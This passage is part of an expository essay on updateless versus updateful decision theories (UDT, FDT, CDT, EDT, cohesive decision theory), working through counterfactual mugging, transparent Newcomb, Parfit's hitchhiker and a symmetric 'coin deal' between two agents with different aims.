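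*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) treats this as a variant of counterfactual mugging with added twists. A commenter under Dai's post analysed it more as a contest between a winner and a loser. While neither maximizer knows which one it is, they face "a full-fledged Prisoner's Dilemma", and both do better if the winner will hand over control. Once the winner knows that it has won, it chooses between 10¹⁰ paperclips and none, and the loser has nothing to bargain with. B is in the same position after heads. The commenter found it suspicious that learning a fact would make both parties worse off whatever the fact was. They changed position several times and ended up not knowing what the winner should do.

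Unlike your payment to Omega, A's payment has a benefit in the actual world, where it is worth 7.07 to B. A doesn't care about B's aims, but if it cared even a little, it could count that gain by considering only the heads outcome.

### Paying on both sides of the coin

Chris Leong and the LessWrong user cousin_it independently came up with a symmetric version of the mugging, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Omega tosses a coin, tells you how it landed, and asks you for $100 either way. It then gives you $10,000 if it predicts you would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

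| Policy | After heads | After tails | Ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after both | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay after heads only | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay after tails only | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If you pay after tails only, you get exactly the same results as someone who pays in Nesov's problem. Paying whichever way the coin lands amounts to accepting two muggings at once. In each outcome you pay for one and collect the reward for the other, so you end up $9,900 richer either way.

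Leong took this as a counterexample to the principle that an agent should consider only the outcomes that fit what it has observed. He argued that an agent following the principle refuses after both heads and tails, so it always ends up with nothing. Cousin_it added that he couldn't think of an opposite case, in which ignoring the outcome that didn't happen leaves an agent better off for certain.

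One critic replied that you can pay in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma without caring about the other outcome, because Omega hands over the $10,000 in the world you are in. Omega's prediction is about what you would have done if the coin had landed the other way, and you would presumably have made the same choice. The critic compared this to a prisoner's dilemma between twins whose rooms are painted different colours. The colour shouldn't affect what either twin does, and the side of the coin shouldn't affect your choice either. An updateful agent that takes linked choices into account can therefore pay in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma and consistently refuse in the mugging.

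Leong conceded that the objection worked, and suggested asking for $200 after tails and $100 after heads, so that the two choices are no longer symmetric. This change is probably too small to help. After tails, an updateful agent would still pay the $200 if paying raised the probability of getting the $10,000 by more than two percentage points, and someone willing to pay $200 after tails would very likely pay $100 after heads. The agent would need to be updateless only if the two choices were almost completely unrelated.

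The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma is more like the two-region deal than the coin deal. In the coin deal, A pays after heads and would collect only after tails, so it never does both in the same outcome.

### Gains for the payer and gains for someone else

In *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018), Abram Demski calls a problem "all-upside" if an updateless choice is better for the agent in the situation it is actually in. In "mixed-upside" problems such as counterfactual mugging, the gain goes to other possible versions of the agent, which the deciding agent no longer believes are real. Whether the choice was good then depends entirely on the prior.

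Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is one of the all-upside cases. In Yudkowsky's telling, you are dying of thirst in the desert when a driver stops. You are both completely selfish, and the driver is extremely good at reading faces. He offers to drive you to town if you will give him $100 from a cash machine when you get there. You would like to say yes and mean it, but you know that once you are in town you will have no reason to pay. So your yes is a lie, and the driver sees this and leaves you to die.

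According to *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, CDT and EDT agents both fail this test. By the time they reach the cash machine, they have already been rescued. Paying can't cause the rescue, and an EDT agent that is already safe in town gets no good news from learning that it pays. An agent that would pay anyway gets the lift, survives, and pays $100.

The person at the cash machine is already safe, so it may seem odd to say that the gain goes to them. A commenter objected similarly to Demski's definition, saying that in both all-upside and mixed-upside problems the gain goes to a different possible self. Demski's distinction is easier to apply in the form that came up in reply, which treats the choice as a commitment that is certain to improve things in an all-upside case but is a gamble in a mixed-upside case.

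| Problem | What a policy of paying changes | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Alive and $100 poorer, instead of dead | All-upside |
| Counterfactual prisoner's dilemma | $9,900 better off after heads and after tails | All-upside |
| Two-region deal, both pay | Each agent better off by 4.14 | All-upside |
| Counterfactual mugging | $10,000 better off after heads, $100 worse off after tails | Mixed-upside |
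| Coin deal, both pay | A worse off by 2.93 after heads and better off by 7.07 after tails, B the reverse | Mixed-upside |

The hitchhiker's place in the table depends on the driver never misreading a face. If he sometimes does, a few liars will get to town and keep the $100 that a policy of paying would have cost them. Such a policy is then a gamble, though still an excellent one.

Yudkowsky ran into the same distinction in 2009. He believed that his timeless decision theory could handle Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma between similar agents, and Parfit's hitchhiker, but he couldn't make it handle counterfactual mugging. According to Demski, it is quite possible to build a decision theory that gets the all-upside cases right and the mixed-upside ones wrong, while a natural theory that handles the mixed-upside cases would probably handle the others too. So you can know that an agent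 would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker without knowing whether it would keep the coin deal.

Mixed-upside cases also leave more room for a reasonable agent to refuse. In an example from a comment under Demski's post, Omega asks for $10 now and would have given you $1 million in an outcome that you had always thought very unlikely. If you gave that outcome less than about one chance in 100,000, paying was a bad policy even before you learned anything, and the commenter calls such an Omega "a cheapskate not worth dealing with". The commenter adds that the case changes if Omega has altered your counterpart's beliefs so that it considers its own world the likely one. Each version of you then has some power over what the other gets, and paying becomes more like cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. The mugging now involves a second party with its own view of the bet, as the coin deal did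 from the start.

The coin deal is mixed-upside for both A and B, and the outcome that is good for one is bad for the other. One of them therefore has to pay every time, knowing that it would have been better off with no deal. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, half of those who would pay Omega never have to, because the coin lands heads and they collect $10,000.

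## How does an updateless agent keep the deal?

An updateless agent in A's position first picks a policy using the prior, and only then uses the fact that the coin landed heads. In the coin deal, this takes four steps.

1. List the policies. A has no money after tails and so nothing to decide, which means that its policies differ only in what they prescribe after heads. To keep the list short, suppose that A either pays half or keeps everything.
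2. Score each policy by the prior, with heads and tails at one half each. We take the link between A and B as given, so B pays after tails if A's policy is to pay after heads. Paying scores 7.07 and keeping scores 5.
3. Pick the policy with the higher score, which is paying.
4. Look up what this policy prescribes for the actual observation. A has seen heads, so it spends 50 units on telescopes.

An updateful agent brings in the observation at the second step instead of the fourth. Let w be a way the world might be, P(w) its prior probability, and u the value to the agent of what happens there. The updateless agent chooses the policy π with the highest

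Σ P(w) × u(w, π),

while the updateful agent, having observed o, chooses the act a with the highest

Σ P(w | o) × u(w, a).

| | Worth to A in the heads world | Worth to A in the tails world | Updateless score | Updateful score after heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay** | 7.07 | 7.07 | ½ × 7.07 + ½ × 7.07 = 7.07 | 1 × 7.07 + 0 × 7.07 = 7.07 |
| **Keep** | 10 | 0 | ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 | 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10 |

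The two agents disagree only about how much weight to give each world. They agree on what each world would be worth and that B's choice is correlated with A's.

The result depends on the link as well as the weights. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe such links with a dependence function, which gives the other party's policy for every policy the agent might adopt. If A pays with probability p, and B then pays with probability F(p), A's updateless score is

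5 − 1.46p + 3.54F(p).

With a perfect link, F(p) = p, and the score rises steadily to 7.07 when A is certain to pay. But if F(p) is the same whatever A does, increasing p only lowers the score. An updateless CDT agent treats F(p) as fixed because nothing it does causes B to pay, so it keeps the money even though it has not updated.

In MacDermott and colleagues' formulas, a CDT agent maximises E[U | do(act), observations], where "do" means setting the act from outside instead of treating it as evidence. An EDT agent maximises E[U | act, observations]. For FDT they propose E[U | do(decision rule)], which differs from both by leaving out the observations and by evaluating a rule instead of an act. They point out that an updateless version of CDT would also leave the $1,000 behind when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, so in that problem leaving out the observations is enough.

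### When updating makes no difference

In most decisions the two formulas pick the same act, because what happens after one observation doesn't depend on what the agent would have done after another. The updateless score then splits into a separate sum for each observation, and the agent maximizes the total by choosing the best act for each. For example, when you decide whether to take an umbrella in the rain, you can ignore what you would have done on a dry day. The score for the coin deal doesn't split this way, because what B does after tails depends on what A would do after heads.

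In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) accept that conditioning on one's observations is usually the best policy. They argue that an agent choosing among policies can behave as if it had updated whenever that is best, but an agent that updates can't always act as it would have if it had chosen a policy.

### Observations as inputs

In Wei Dai's 2009 proposal, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent never updates. (The name "updateless decision theory", or UDT, came later, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*.) Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S, which receives a string X containing all its memories and sense data and must return an output string Y. He treats the physical world as a program that calls S at some point. If S returns Y when given X, every program that calls S with X gets Y back.

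The agent doesn't know which program its world is, so its designer gives S a list of programs it cares about, P₁, P₂, P₃, …. Each program has an execution history, which is a full record of what happens when it runs. The utility function evaluates these histories jointly, as a list ⟨E₁, E₂, E₃, …⟩. If the agent cares about what happens in each world independently of the others, this reduces to a probability for each program and a utility for each history. The probabilities form the agent's prior, which is then a set of fixed weights within its preferences.

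For each possible output, S estimates how all the programs would run if it returned that output. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility. The estimates come from a placeholder that Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine". He had no account of how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical facts it hasn't worked out, and he left open how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

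We can put the coin deal into this form by writing one program for heads and one for tails, each with a weight of one half. After the toss, A's algorithm receives an input that includes "heads". The tails program never calls the algorithm with that input. Dai would let A ignore the tails program if it were also logically independent of A's output, since it would then contribute the same amount to every option. But the tails program contains B, whose choice is correlated with A's, so A has to count that program at its original weight. Dai notes that there is "no need to set the probabilities of those programs to 0 and renormalize".

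The input therefore determines which question the algorithm is answering, and so which parts of which programs its answer will fill in, but it doesn't remove any program from the list.

### Choosing the whole mapping

Dai's first version picks one output for the input it has received. He had assumed that an agent doing this would follow the best overall policy, because it takes into account how its other instances would respond, but he then found a problem in which it might not.

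Omega copies you and numbers the copies 1 and 2. You see that your number is 1. Each copy must choose option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike.

Copy 1 considers what would happen if it chose A. If it concludes that copy 2 would also choose A, then by symmetry copy 2 would choose B if copy 1 did, and both options look worthless. If it concludes that copy 2 would choose B, then by symmetry both options appear to pay $10. Either way, copy 1 is indifferent, so it might as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

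The revised version, UDT1.1, puts the input aside at first and compares whole mappings from inputs to outputs.

| Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two mappings tie for best. Both copies run the same code, so they break the tie in the same way, perhaps in favour of the third row. Each then looks up its own number in the chosen mapping, so they choose differently.

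McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets the two versions side by side. If E is a list of execution histories and M is the probability that the mathematical intuition gives it, an agent using the first version picks the output Y with the highest

Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E),

and an agent using UDT1.1 picks the mapping f with the highest

Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

and then returns f(X). The second sum doesn't contain X. An agent that remembers which mapping came out best never has to calculate expected utility again, however many observations it makes.

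One reader disputed that the first version had failed, arguing that a suitable mathematical intuition would lead each copy to the right choice. Another called this cheating, because whoever built the intuition would have had to pick the winning strategy beforehand.

The two versions agree in the coin deal because A has a choice after only one of the observations. But the revision is limited for deals in general, because Dai offered it for agents with the same source code and preferences, and A and B want different things. Suppose A tried to pick instructions for both of them. By A's values, the best pair would have A spend everything on forests after heads and B spend everything on forests after tails, for a score of 10. B would pick the opposite pair. If each then followed its own part of its own plan, both would keep all the money for their own causes. The deal survives only if A's list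 is restricted to policies that B would mirror, and the stipulated link ensures this. Dai suspected that logical links alone might never be enough to get agents with different preferences to a fair outcome, since they hadn't been enough even for two copies of one agent.

### The same idea in academic philosophy

The philosopher Christopher Meacham came to much the same rule from a different problem. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) doesn't cite Dai, and a draft (Meacham 2009) is dated May, nearly three months before Dai's post.

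His starting point was a puzzle about Eve and an apple, due to Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts the apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. A piece is worth its size to her, and the whole apple is worth 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she also loses 10 by being expelled from Eden. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking one more never turns a finite number into an infinite one, so she is always better off taking it. So she takes them all and ends up with −9.

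Eve would do well if she could bind herself in advance to stop after, say, the hundredth piece. Arntzenius and his co-authors concluded that her trouble comes from being unable to bind herself, not from a flaw in standard decision theory. Meacham objected that an Eve who can bind herself faces a different problem, with extra options. He then gave a rule that allows her to stop even if she can't bind herself.

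The rule, cohesive decision theory, evaluates comprehensive strategies. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face, where a decision problem consists of the agent's current beliefs, current values and available acts. The agent scores each strategy CS by

Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w),

where ic stands for its initial degrees of belief and iu for its initial utilities. It then performs whatever act the best strategy assigns to the problem in front of it. The expression ic(w : CS) can be filled in evidentially, as the probability of w given that the agent follows CS, or causally. An A that used the evidential version would keep the coin deal, because its following a paying strategy is evidence that B does too. With the causal version it would keep the money, like any other updateless CDT agent.

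Meacham used the theory mainly as a counterexample, and he discussed it as a theory in its own right mostly in a long footnote. Philosophers now sometimes mention it. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein name it alongside FDT as a theory that agrees with EDT in Newcomb's problem.

Soares and Fallenstein cite both Dai and Meacham and call the shared idea policy selection. They illustrate it with a blackmail case in which a researcher who can predict an AI agent perfectly has a computer virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. Once the virus is released, only a $100 million payment from the agent will stop it. The researcher hates risk and will release the virus only if the agent is going to pay. An updateful CDT agent that finds the virus already released would rather lose $100 million than $150 million, so it pays, and the researcher, having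 predicted this, releases the virus. An agent that selects policies compares paying if the virus is released with refusing to pay. It chooses to refuse because the researcher will then never release the virus, and so it loses nothing.

In Demski's terms, this is an all-upside case, unlike the coin deal, because an agent that would refuse never has to actually refuse and take the loss.

Soares and Fallenstein treat UDT as a combination of two ideas, policy selection and the view of linked choices that UDT shares with FDT. To show why the second is needed, they change the blackmail case so that the researcher predicts from a stolen copy of the agent's original code. An updateless CDT agent still pays, because nothing it does now can affect the copy.

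### What an updateless agent knows

Despite its name, an updateless agent needs its observations to find out which part of its policy applies. *Another attempt to explain UDT* remarks that, in counterfactual mugging, updating on how the coin landed "doesn't affect anything". That is true of the scores, but the agent still has to know how the coin landed to follow its policy.

Dai gives an example in which an updateless agent behaves exactly like one that updates. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them one at a time without putting them back, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball is red. Its score rises with the probability it gave to the colour drawn. The best mapping from past draws to predictions gives the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. So the agent begins at 5/10, moves to 4/9 after one red ball and to 3/8 after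 two. In Dai's sample run, all the red balls are gone after seven draws, and the agent gives red a probability of zero for the last three.

A can also use what it knows about the coin. Suppose that after the toss a stranger offers to double any money A stakes on how the coin landed. A's best policy is to bet on whichever side it saw, so after seeing heads it bets on heads. It still pays for telescopes, because B's payment is correlated with A's, whereas nothing in the tails world depends on whether A takes the bet after heads.

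Meacham makes the same point about his own theory. The agent ignores its current beliefs when it compares strategies, but each strategy assigns an act based on those beliefs.

### No earlier promise

The procedure doesn't require A to have promised anything earlier. Meacham stresses that cohesive decision theory requires no willpower, plans, foresight or earlier commitment, and contrasts it in this respect with proposals by Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen. It's still natural to think of A as keeping its word. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* recommends thinking of such choices as cooperation with one's past self, and argues that this makes the same recommendations easier to accept.

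Suppose engineers build A after the toss, and the first thing A learns is that the coin landed heads. A has never been uncertain about the coin. It can still score both policies by giving heads and tails a weight of one half each, and if it is updateless, it pays. A needs a prior for this calculation, and which prior it should use is a separate problem.

The scoring assumes that the agent will carry out the policy, and Meacham admits that this has an awkward result. An alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but expects that she would start drinking if she went. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so the theory recommends going. Likewise, a high score for paying would not help an agent that doubted whether it would hand over the money after heads.

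### Caring about one's own world

Words like "I", "here" and "now" are indexical, meaning they refer to different things depending on who uses them, where and when. Values can be indexical too, such as wanting money to go to "me" or wanting forests in "the world I'm in".

Dai's utility function can't represent indexical values, because execution histories describe each world from the outside. A history can record that copy 1 gets $10 and copy 2 gets nothing, but not which of them is me. If the function favours copy 1, copy 2 will favour copy 1 too, because it has the same function. In a later post, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai writes that UDT deals with indexical values by implicitly assuming that the agent has none.

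A's love of forests causes no difficulty, since forests after heads and forests after tails both count, at half weight each. But if A cared only about forests in whichever outcome it turned out to be in, it would give no weight to forests in the tails world after seeing heads, and vice versa. No fixed function over histories can change its weights this way. A function could ignore the tails world from the start, but an agent with that function would never have wanted the deal, which it would score at 3.54, against 5 without it. So when an updateful A sees heads and stops counting the tails world, its choice looks, in Dai's framework, like the result of an indexical value.

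The same difficulty affects the A that wanted forests only in its own region and didn't know which of two regions it was in. It can't use UDT until "my region" is replaced with a description that is the same for both copies. One obvious replacement is the sum of what the two As would get. Keeping is then worth 10 + 0 = 10, and paying is worth 7.07 + 7.07 = 14.14, so the richer A pays. But it pays because it now cares about the other A's forests, which it didn't before.

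While A doesn't know where it is, it would welcome this change of values, because the change raises its expectation from 5 to 7.07. Once it knows it is the richer one, it would refuse. Dai says that indexical values are not reflectively consistent, because an agent that has them and can change itself has a reason to get rid of them.

Indexical values also weaken another reason to pay. Cooper et al. study CDT agents that think they might be simulations run by a predictor. In counterfactual mugging, you might think you are equally likely to be the real person after tails or a simulation that Omega runs after heads to predict whether you would pay. Paying then has the same expected gain as it had before the toss, $4,950, even for a CDT agent. But this calculation counts the real person's $10,000 as a gain to the simulation. If you care only about what happens to you, refusing loses you nothing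 if you are the simulation, because you would never receive the money, and it saves you $100 if you are real.

People do seem to care specially about themselves and their own world. One commenter under Dai's post thinks this is a mistake, at least for a rational agent. The commenter compares copies who each favour themselves to a person whose present and future selves disagree about when to enjoy something, and argues that a rational agent would settle both disagreements by negotiating internally. Another commenter points out that giving up these indexical values wouldn't be enough, since an updateful agent can fail to be reflectively consistent even without them. Dai regards the problem as open and says he is no longer sure that UDT is on the right track.

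Meacham's theory has two forms that treat such a payer differently. The first uses the agent's initial utilities, so an A that stops caring about the tails world when it sees heads still pays. The second keeps the initial beliefs but uses the agent's current utilities, so the same A values paying at ½ × 7.07 and keeping the money at ½ × 10, and it doesn't pay.

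## Can functional decision theory keep the deal if it updates?

An agent could treat linked choices as FDT does and still update on what it observes. It would then keep the two-region deal but renege on the coin deal.

### What an FDT agent does with an observation

Yudkowsky and Soares write CDT and FDT as nearly the same formula. Let x be what the agent has observed and V the value of the outcome. A CDT agent picks the act a with the highest

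E(V | do(act = a), observation = x),

while an FDT agent picks the act with the highest

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

P is the agent's probabilities, G is a graph of what depends on what, x is what she saw, and FDT(P, G, x) is the decision procedure's output given these inputs. The CDT agent conditions on x, so she rules out every world that doesn't fit what she saw. The FDT agent uses x only to pick which output she imagines changing. If she had seen y, she would have imagined a change in FDT(P, G, y).

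The difference matters when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the agent sees that both boxes are full. The predictor is right 99 per cent of the time and, unlike Drescher's, predicts only whether the agent would leave the $1,000 if it saw both boxes full.

CDT and EDT agents condition on seeing the million, compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000, and take both boxes. An FDT agent asks how much she would get on average if her procedure left the $1,000 whenever she saw that the second box was full. The predictor would foresee this 99 times in 100, and she would get the million. The other time, she would find the second box empty and take the $1,000. This policy averages $990,010. If her procedure took both boxes, she would get $1,001,000 one time in 100 and $1,000 otherwise, which averages $11,000. So she leaves the $1,000, even though she can see the million.

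The agent's calculation includes worlds where the box is empty, even though she knows she isn't in one of them. Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly condition on the box being full in one line of their working, but their figures follow only if the agent doesn't condition on this.

They apply the same reasoning to a blackmail case like the one with the computer virus, but with a blackmailer who can be wrong. She demands $1,000 and threatens $1,000,000 of damage, and 0.09 per cent of the time she wrongly predicts that the agent will pay. A policy of refusing therefore costs $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 she demands. An FDT agent follows that policy even after receiving the blackmail letter, when the agent knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will lead to the $1,000,000 of damage.

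Functional decision theory's formula picks an act rather than a policy. In two notes, Yudkowsky and Soares say they would prefer the agent to choose a whole policy and then look up her act in it. They leave this out to keep the paper simple, and as far as they can tell, it matters only in dilemmas with several agents. The coin deal has two agents, so the omission matters there.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that FDT is still updateless when the agent picks only her current act, because she evaluates that act without conditioning on what she has seen.

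### Six theories instead of three

MacDermott and colleagues treat the kind of dependence an agent recognises and whether it updates as separate questions. A theory can be evidential, causal or functional, and any of these can be updateful or updateless. In their formulas below, D is the act, R is the decision rule that assigns an act to each observation, and "obs" is what the agent has observed.

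| | Updateful | Updateless |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidential** | EDT: E[U ∣ D, obs] | Updateless EDT: E[U ∣ R] |
| **Causal** | CDT: E[U ∣ do(D), obs] | Updateless CDT: E[U ∣ do(R)] |
| **Functional** | Updateful FDT: E[U ∣ do(D), obs] | FDT: E[U ∣ do(R)] |

The formulas for causal and functional decision theory look identical because the difference is in the model the agent uses. In a physical causal model, changing what one twin does does not affect the other twin, while in a logical-causal model the change affects every system that runs or predicts the same rule.

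An agent using updateful FDT reasons that its act determines its decision rule, and therefore what its twins do, but it considers only worlds that fit its observations. MacDermott and colleagues knew of no earlier account of this theory, although they see some resemblance to a 2012 proposal by Spohn.

Evaluating rules instead of acts isn't enough to make an agent updateless. If the agent still conditions on what it has seen, evaluating rules rarely makes a difference, and MacDermott and colleagues find it hard to construct a reasonable problem where it would.

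They also recommend that predictions in such problems depend on the agent's rule, not on her act. Otherwise she could decide to leave the $1,000 only when the million is missing, and any prediction about her would be wrong. The coin deal already has this form because A has no money and nothing to decide after tails, so B's choice can be linked only to what A would do after heads.

The first three columns below are MacDermott and colleagues' results. The last three are derived from their formulas, and the two columns for the deals assume that A and B are linked.

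| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Two-region deal | Coin deal, after heads | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate | Pay | Keep | Refuse |
| **CDT** | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect | Keep | Keep | Refuse |
| **Updateful FDT** | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate | Pay | Keep | Refuse |
| **Updateless EDT** | One box | One box | Cooperate | Pay | Pay | Pay |
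| **Updateless CDT** | One box | One box | Defect | Keep | Keep | Pay |
| **FDT** | One box | One box | Cooperate | Pay | Pay | Pay |

Updating makes no difference in the two-region deal, where only the two forms of CDT don't treat B's payment as linked to A's. In the coin deal, the three updateful agents keep the money because they no longer give the tails world any weight, while an updateless CDT agent keeps it because it treats B's choice as fixed.

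In counterfactual mugging, all three updateless agents pay. The CDT agent pays because MacDermott and colleagues treat a prediction as an effect of the agent's decision rule, so an agent that chooses its rule can cause the prediction. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) similarly explains that updateless CDT succeeds in the transparent Newcomb problem because the agent acts as if it had committed itself before the predictor read its source code. But an updateless CDT agent would refuse to pay if Omega had based its prediction on an old copy of the agent's code, for the same reason that it pays the blackmailer who stole such a copy.

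With an ordinary Omega, counterfactual mugging tests only whether an agent is updateless. The coin deal also requires the agent to recognise a non-causal link, so an updateless CDT agent could pay Omega every time and never give B anything.

Updateful FDT also gives the wrong answer in an easier case, Parfit's hitchhiker. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this problem is exactly equivalent to the transparent Newcomb problem, with safe arrival in town corresponding to the full box. An updateful FDT agent would take both boxes, so it would also refuse to pay the driver, who would foresee this and leave it in the desert. Although updateful FDT cooperates with its twin, it isn't the kind of theory Demski thought possible, one that handles all-upside cases like the hitchhiker but fails mixed-upside ones like the mugging.

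### Where updateful FDT and EDT differ

Updateful FDT and EDT agree in every column of the table, so it is natural to wonder whether they are really different theories. MacDermott and colleagues say that they intuitively disagree about XOR blackmail, a problem that Soares and Fallenstein devised. ("XOR" is the logical term for exactly one of two things being true.)

An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor who never lies finds out whether the rumour is true and writes her a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if the rumour is false and she will pay, or the rumour is true and she won't. She receives the letter, which explains all this.

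An EDT agent who gets the letter pays, because paying would then be evidence that her house has no termites, and refusing would be evidence that it does. But paying doesn't get rid of any termites. If one house in ten has them, people who would pay lose $100,900 on average, while people who would refuse lose $100,000. Yudkowsky and Soares show that CDT and FDT agents both refuse.

An updateful FDT agent should presumably refuse too, since the termites don't depend on her decision procedure. But the formula gives this answer only on one reading. If she first imagines that her procedure pays and then conditions on having received the letter, she concludes that there are no termites, so she pays, just like an EDT agent. She refuses only if she first estimates the chance of termites from the letter and then holds that estimate fixed while she compares her options. MacDermott and colleagues mention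 the case only in passing and don't specify the order of these steps.

This complication doesn't arise for an updateless EDT agent, which refuses to pay. Before any letter arrives, being someone who would pay tells the agent nothing about whether the house has termites, and it costs the agent $1,000 whenever the house has none.

MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT differs from FDT only in problems that may not be well defined, such as the smoking lesion. They think it is probably a good enough substitute for FDT, and it doesn't require a theory of what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output. That makes it attractive for the coin deal, where it requires only that A's choice be good enough evidence of B's.

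### Do A and B run the same procedure?

Soares and Fallenstein say that an agent in the twin prisoner's dilemma should imagine every instance of its decision process choosing the same act. It is less clear what counts as an instance when A sees heads and wants forests, while B would see tails and want telescopes.

Read literally, Yudkowsky and Soares's formula treats A and B as running different functions. A's choice is the output FDT(P, G, heads), and B's would be the output of the same general method with "tails" as its observation and different values built into P. Yudkowsky and Soares treat differences in values this way in their analysis of the smoking lesion, where they assume the lesion changes how much the agent likes smoking. They describe agents with and without the lesion as running two decision functions, and when the agent imagines changing the output of one, the output of the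 other stays the same.

If A reasons like this, imagining itself paying changes nothing about B, so A would keep the money after heads even though it is updateless. It would do the same in the two-region deal. The FDT entries in both columns would change from "pay" to "keep".

*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* analyzes a case where two agents differ only in what they observe. Someone clones a deterministic agent, makes one copy a guard and the other an inmate, and tells each its role. The copies then play a prisoner's dilemma without communicating.

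| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Inmate cooperates** | Inmate 3, guard 4 | Inmate −5, guard 6 |
| **Inmate defects** | Inmate 5, guard −4 | Inmate −1, guard 0 |

The guard's choice is the procedure's output on the input "guard", and the inmate's is its output on "inmate". A function can give different answers to different inputs, so neither output determines the other. Under the published formula, each copy treats the other's choice as fixed and defects. They average −0.5, whereas a policy of cooperating in either role would average 3.5. An agent that knew this game was coming would therefore want to stop using that version of FDT.

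A commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares had said they preferred choosing policies, and the post's author agreed that this solves the problem. The agent then picks one policy for both roles, which is the same fix Dai used for his numbered copies.

The repair only partly helps A and B. A policy for A specifies what A does after each result of the toss, but B still runs a different function because B has different values. A would have to choose for a more general procedure that takes both an agent's values and its observations as inputs. Such a procedure could output "Whoever has the money gives half to the other's aim."

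*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, a 2022 post, similarly suggests that an agent in an asymmetric game be updateless about which side it is playing. The post notes that this works only if the agent gave enough prior probability to being on the other side, and A may never have thought that it might turn out to want telescopes.

### Private knowledge

Nesov raised a related difficulty in early discussions of Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. Suppose you send a perfect simulation of your mind away on a spaceship. As long as you and the simulation receive the same information, you can decide for both. If you learn something it doesn't know, you can't use that knowledge, or any conclusion you draw from it, to decide what the simulation does. Nesov connected this with not updating in counterfactual mugging. He thought an agent could still update if it kept track of which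 parts of its knowledge each link depended on.

A and B both know the odds, the sums of money and each other's aims, but only A knows that the coin landed heads. On Nesov's view, A has to derive "whoever has the money pays" from the shared knowledge, and use the result of the toss only to learn that it has the money. An updateful A goes wrong by giving the tails world no weight and by basing its decision on something B doesn't know.

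The same point applies to the two-region deal, since each agent knows which region it is in and could let that affect its reasoning. Updateful FDT keeps the deal only if the agents' decisions stay linked despite this difference.

When he first responded to Dai's proposal, Yudkowsky considered assuming similarity only with computations that had received the same inputs, though he said he would have to think about whether this worked. This stricter condition fits counterfactual mugging well. To predict whether you would pay after tails, Omega has to consider how you would respond to being told that the coin landed tails and asked for $100, which is the input you received. But B never receives the same input as A, so an agent that followed this rule would pay Omega and still renege on the coin deal.

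The two problems therefore require different beliefs. In the mugging, you only have to think that Omega can predict your response to your own situation, whereas A has to think that its response to one situation is correlated with somebody else's response to a different one.

Symmetry is probably the best argument for such a link. If we swap heads with tails and forests with telescopes in any reasoning that leads A to pay, we get an equally good argument that B should pay for forests. If the procedure doesn't favour one label over another, A pays exactly when B would.

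Cooper and colleagues' definition of a dependence function allows for this. If the other party's policy is always the same as the agent's, they are effectively a copy, whatever makes the policies match. But A and B have the same policy only if we describe their acts in relative terms, such as "give half to the other's aim". The acts are different if we describe them as "buy telescopes" and "buy forests".

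The argument also depends on exact symmetry between A and B, which requires a fair coin, equal sums and the same diminishing returns for both aims. If B stood to receive 90 units instead of 100, A's argument with the labels swapped would no longer describe B's situation. This small difference probably wouldn't change what B does, but A would need another reason to think so.

### Nearly the same procedure

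Even two agents in identical situations might not run exactly the same procedure. According to *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, real agents can only approximate an ideal decision theory and are likely to do so in different ways. For example, one might use more samples than the other to estimate an expected value, or take a different shortcut when a plan is too complicated to work out in full. Their approximations are then different functions, and changing the output of one doesn't change the output of the other.

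Both approximations may still come from the same ideal theory, so learning what one recommends is evidence about what the other recommends. An updateless EDT agent takes this evidence into account and cooperates if the two approximations are similar enough, while an FDT agent that considers only logical effects ignores it and defects.

FDT recommends taking one box even when the predictor is right only 99 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares model that predictor as copying the output of the agent's own function, with occasional errors, so changing the output changes the prediction too. Two approximations of an ideal theory are more like two handwritten copies of the same text, each with a few mistakes, because changing one doesn't change the other.

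The post considers several ways to rescue cooperation:

- The agents might happen to use the same approximation. There are so many possible approximations that this is very unlikely.
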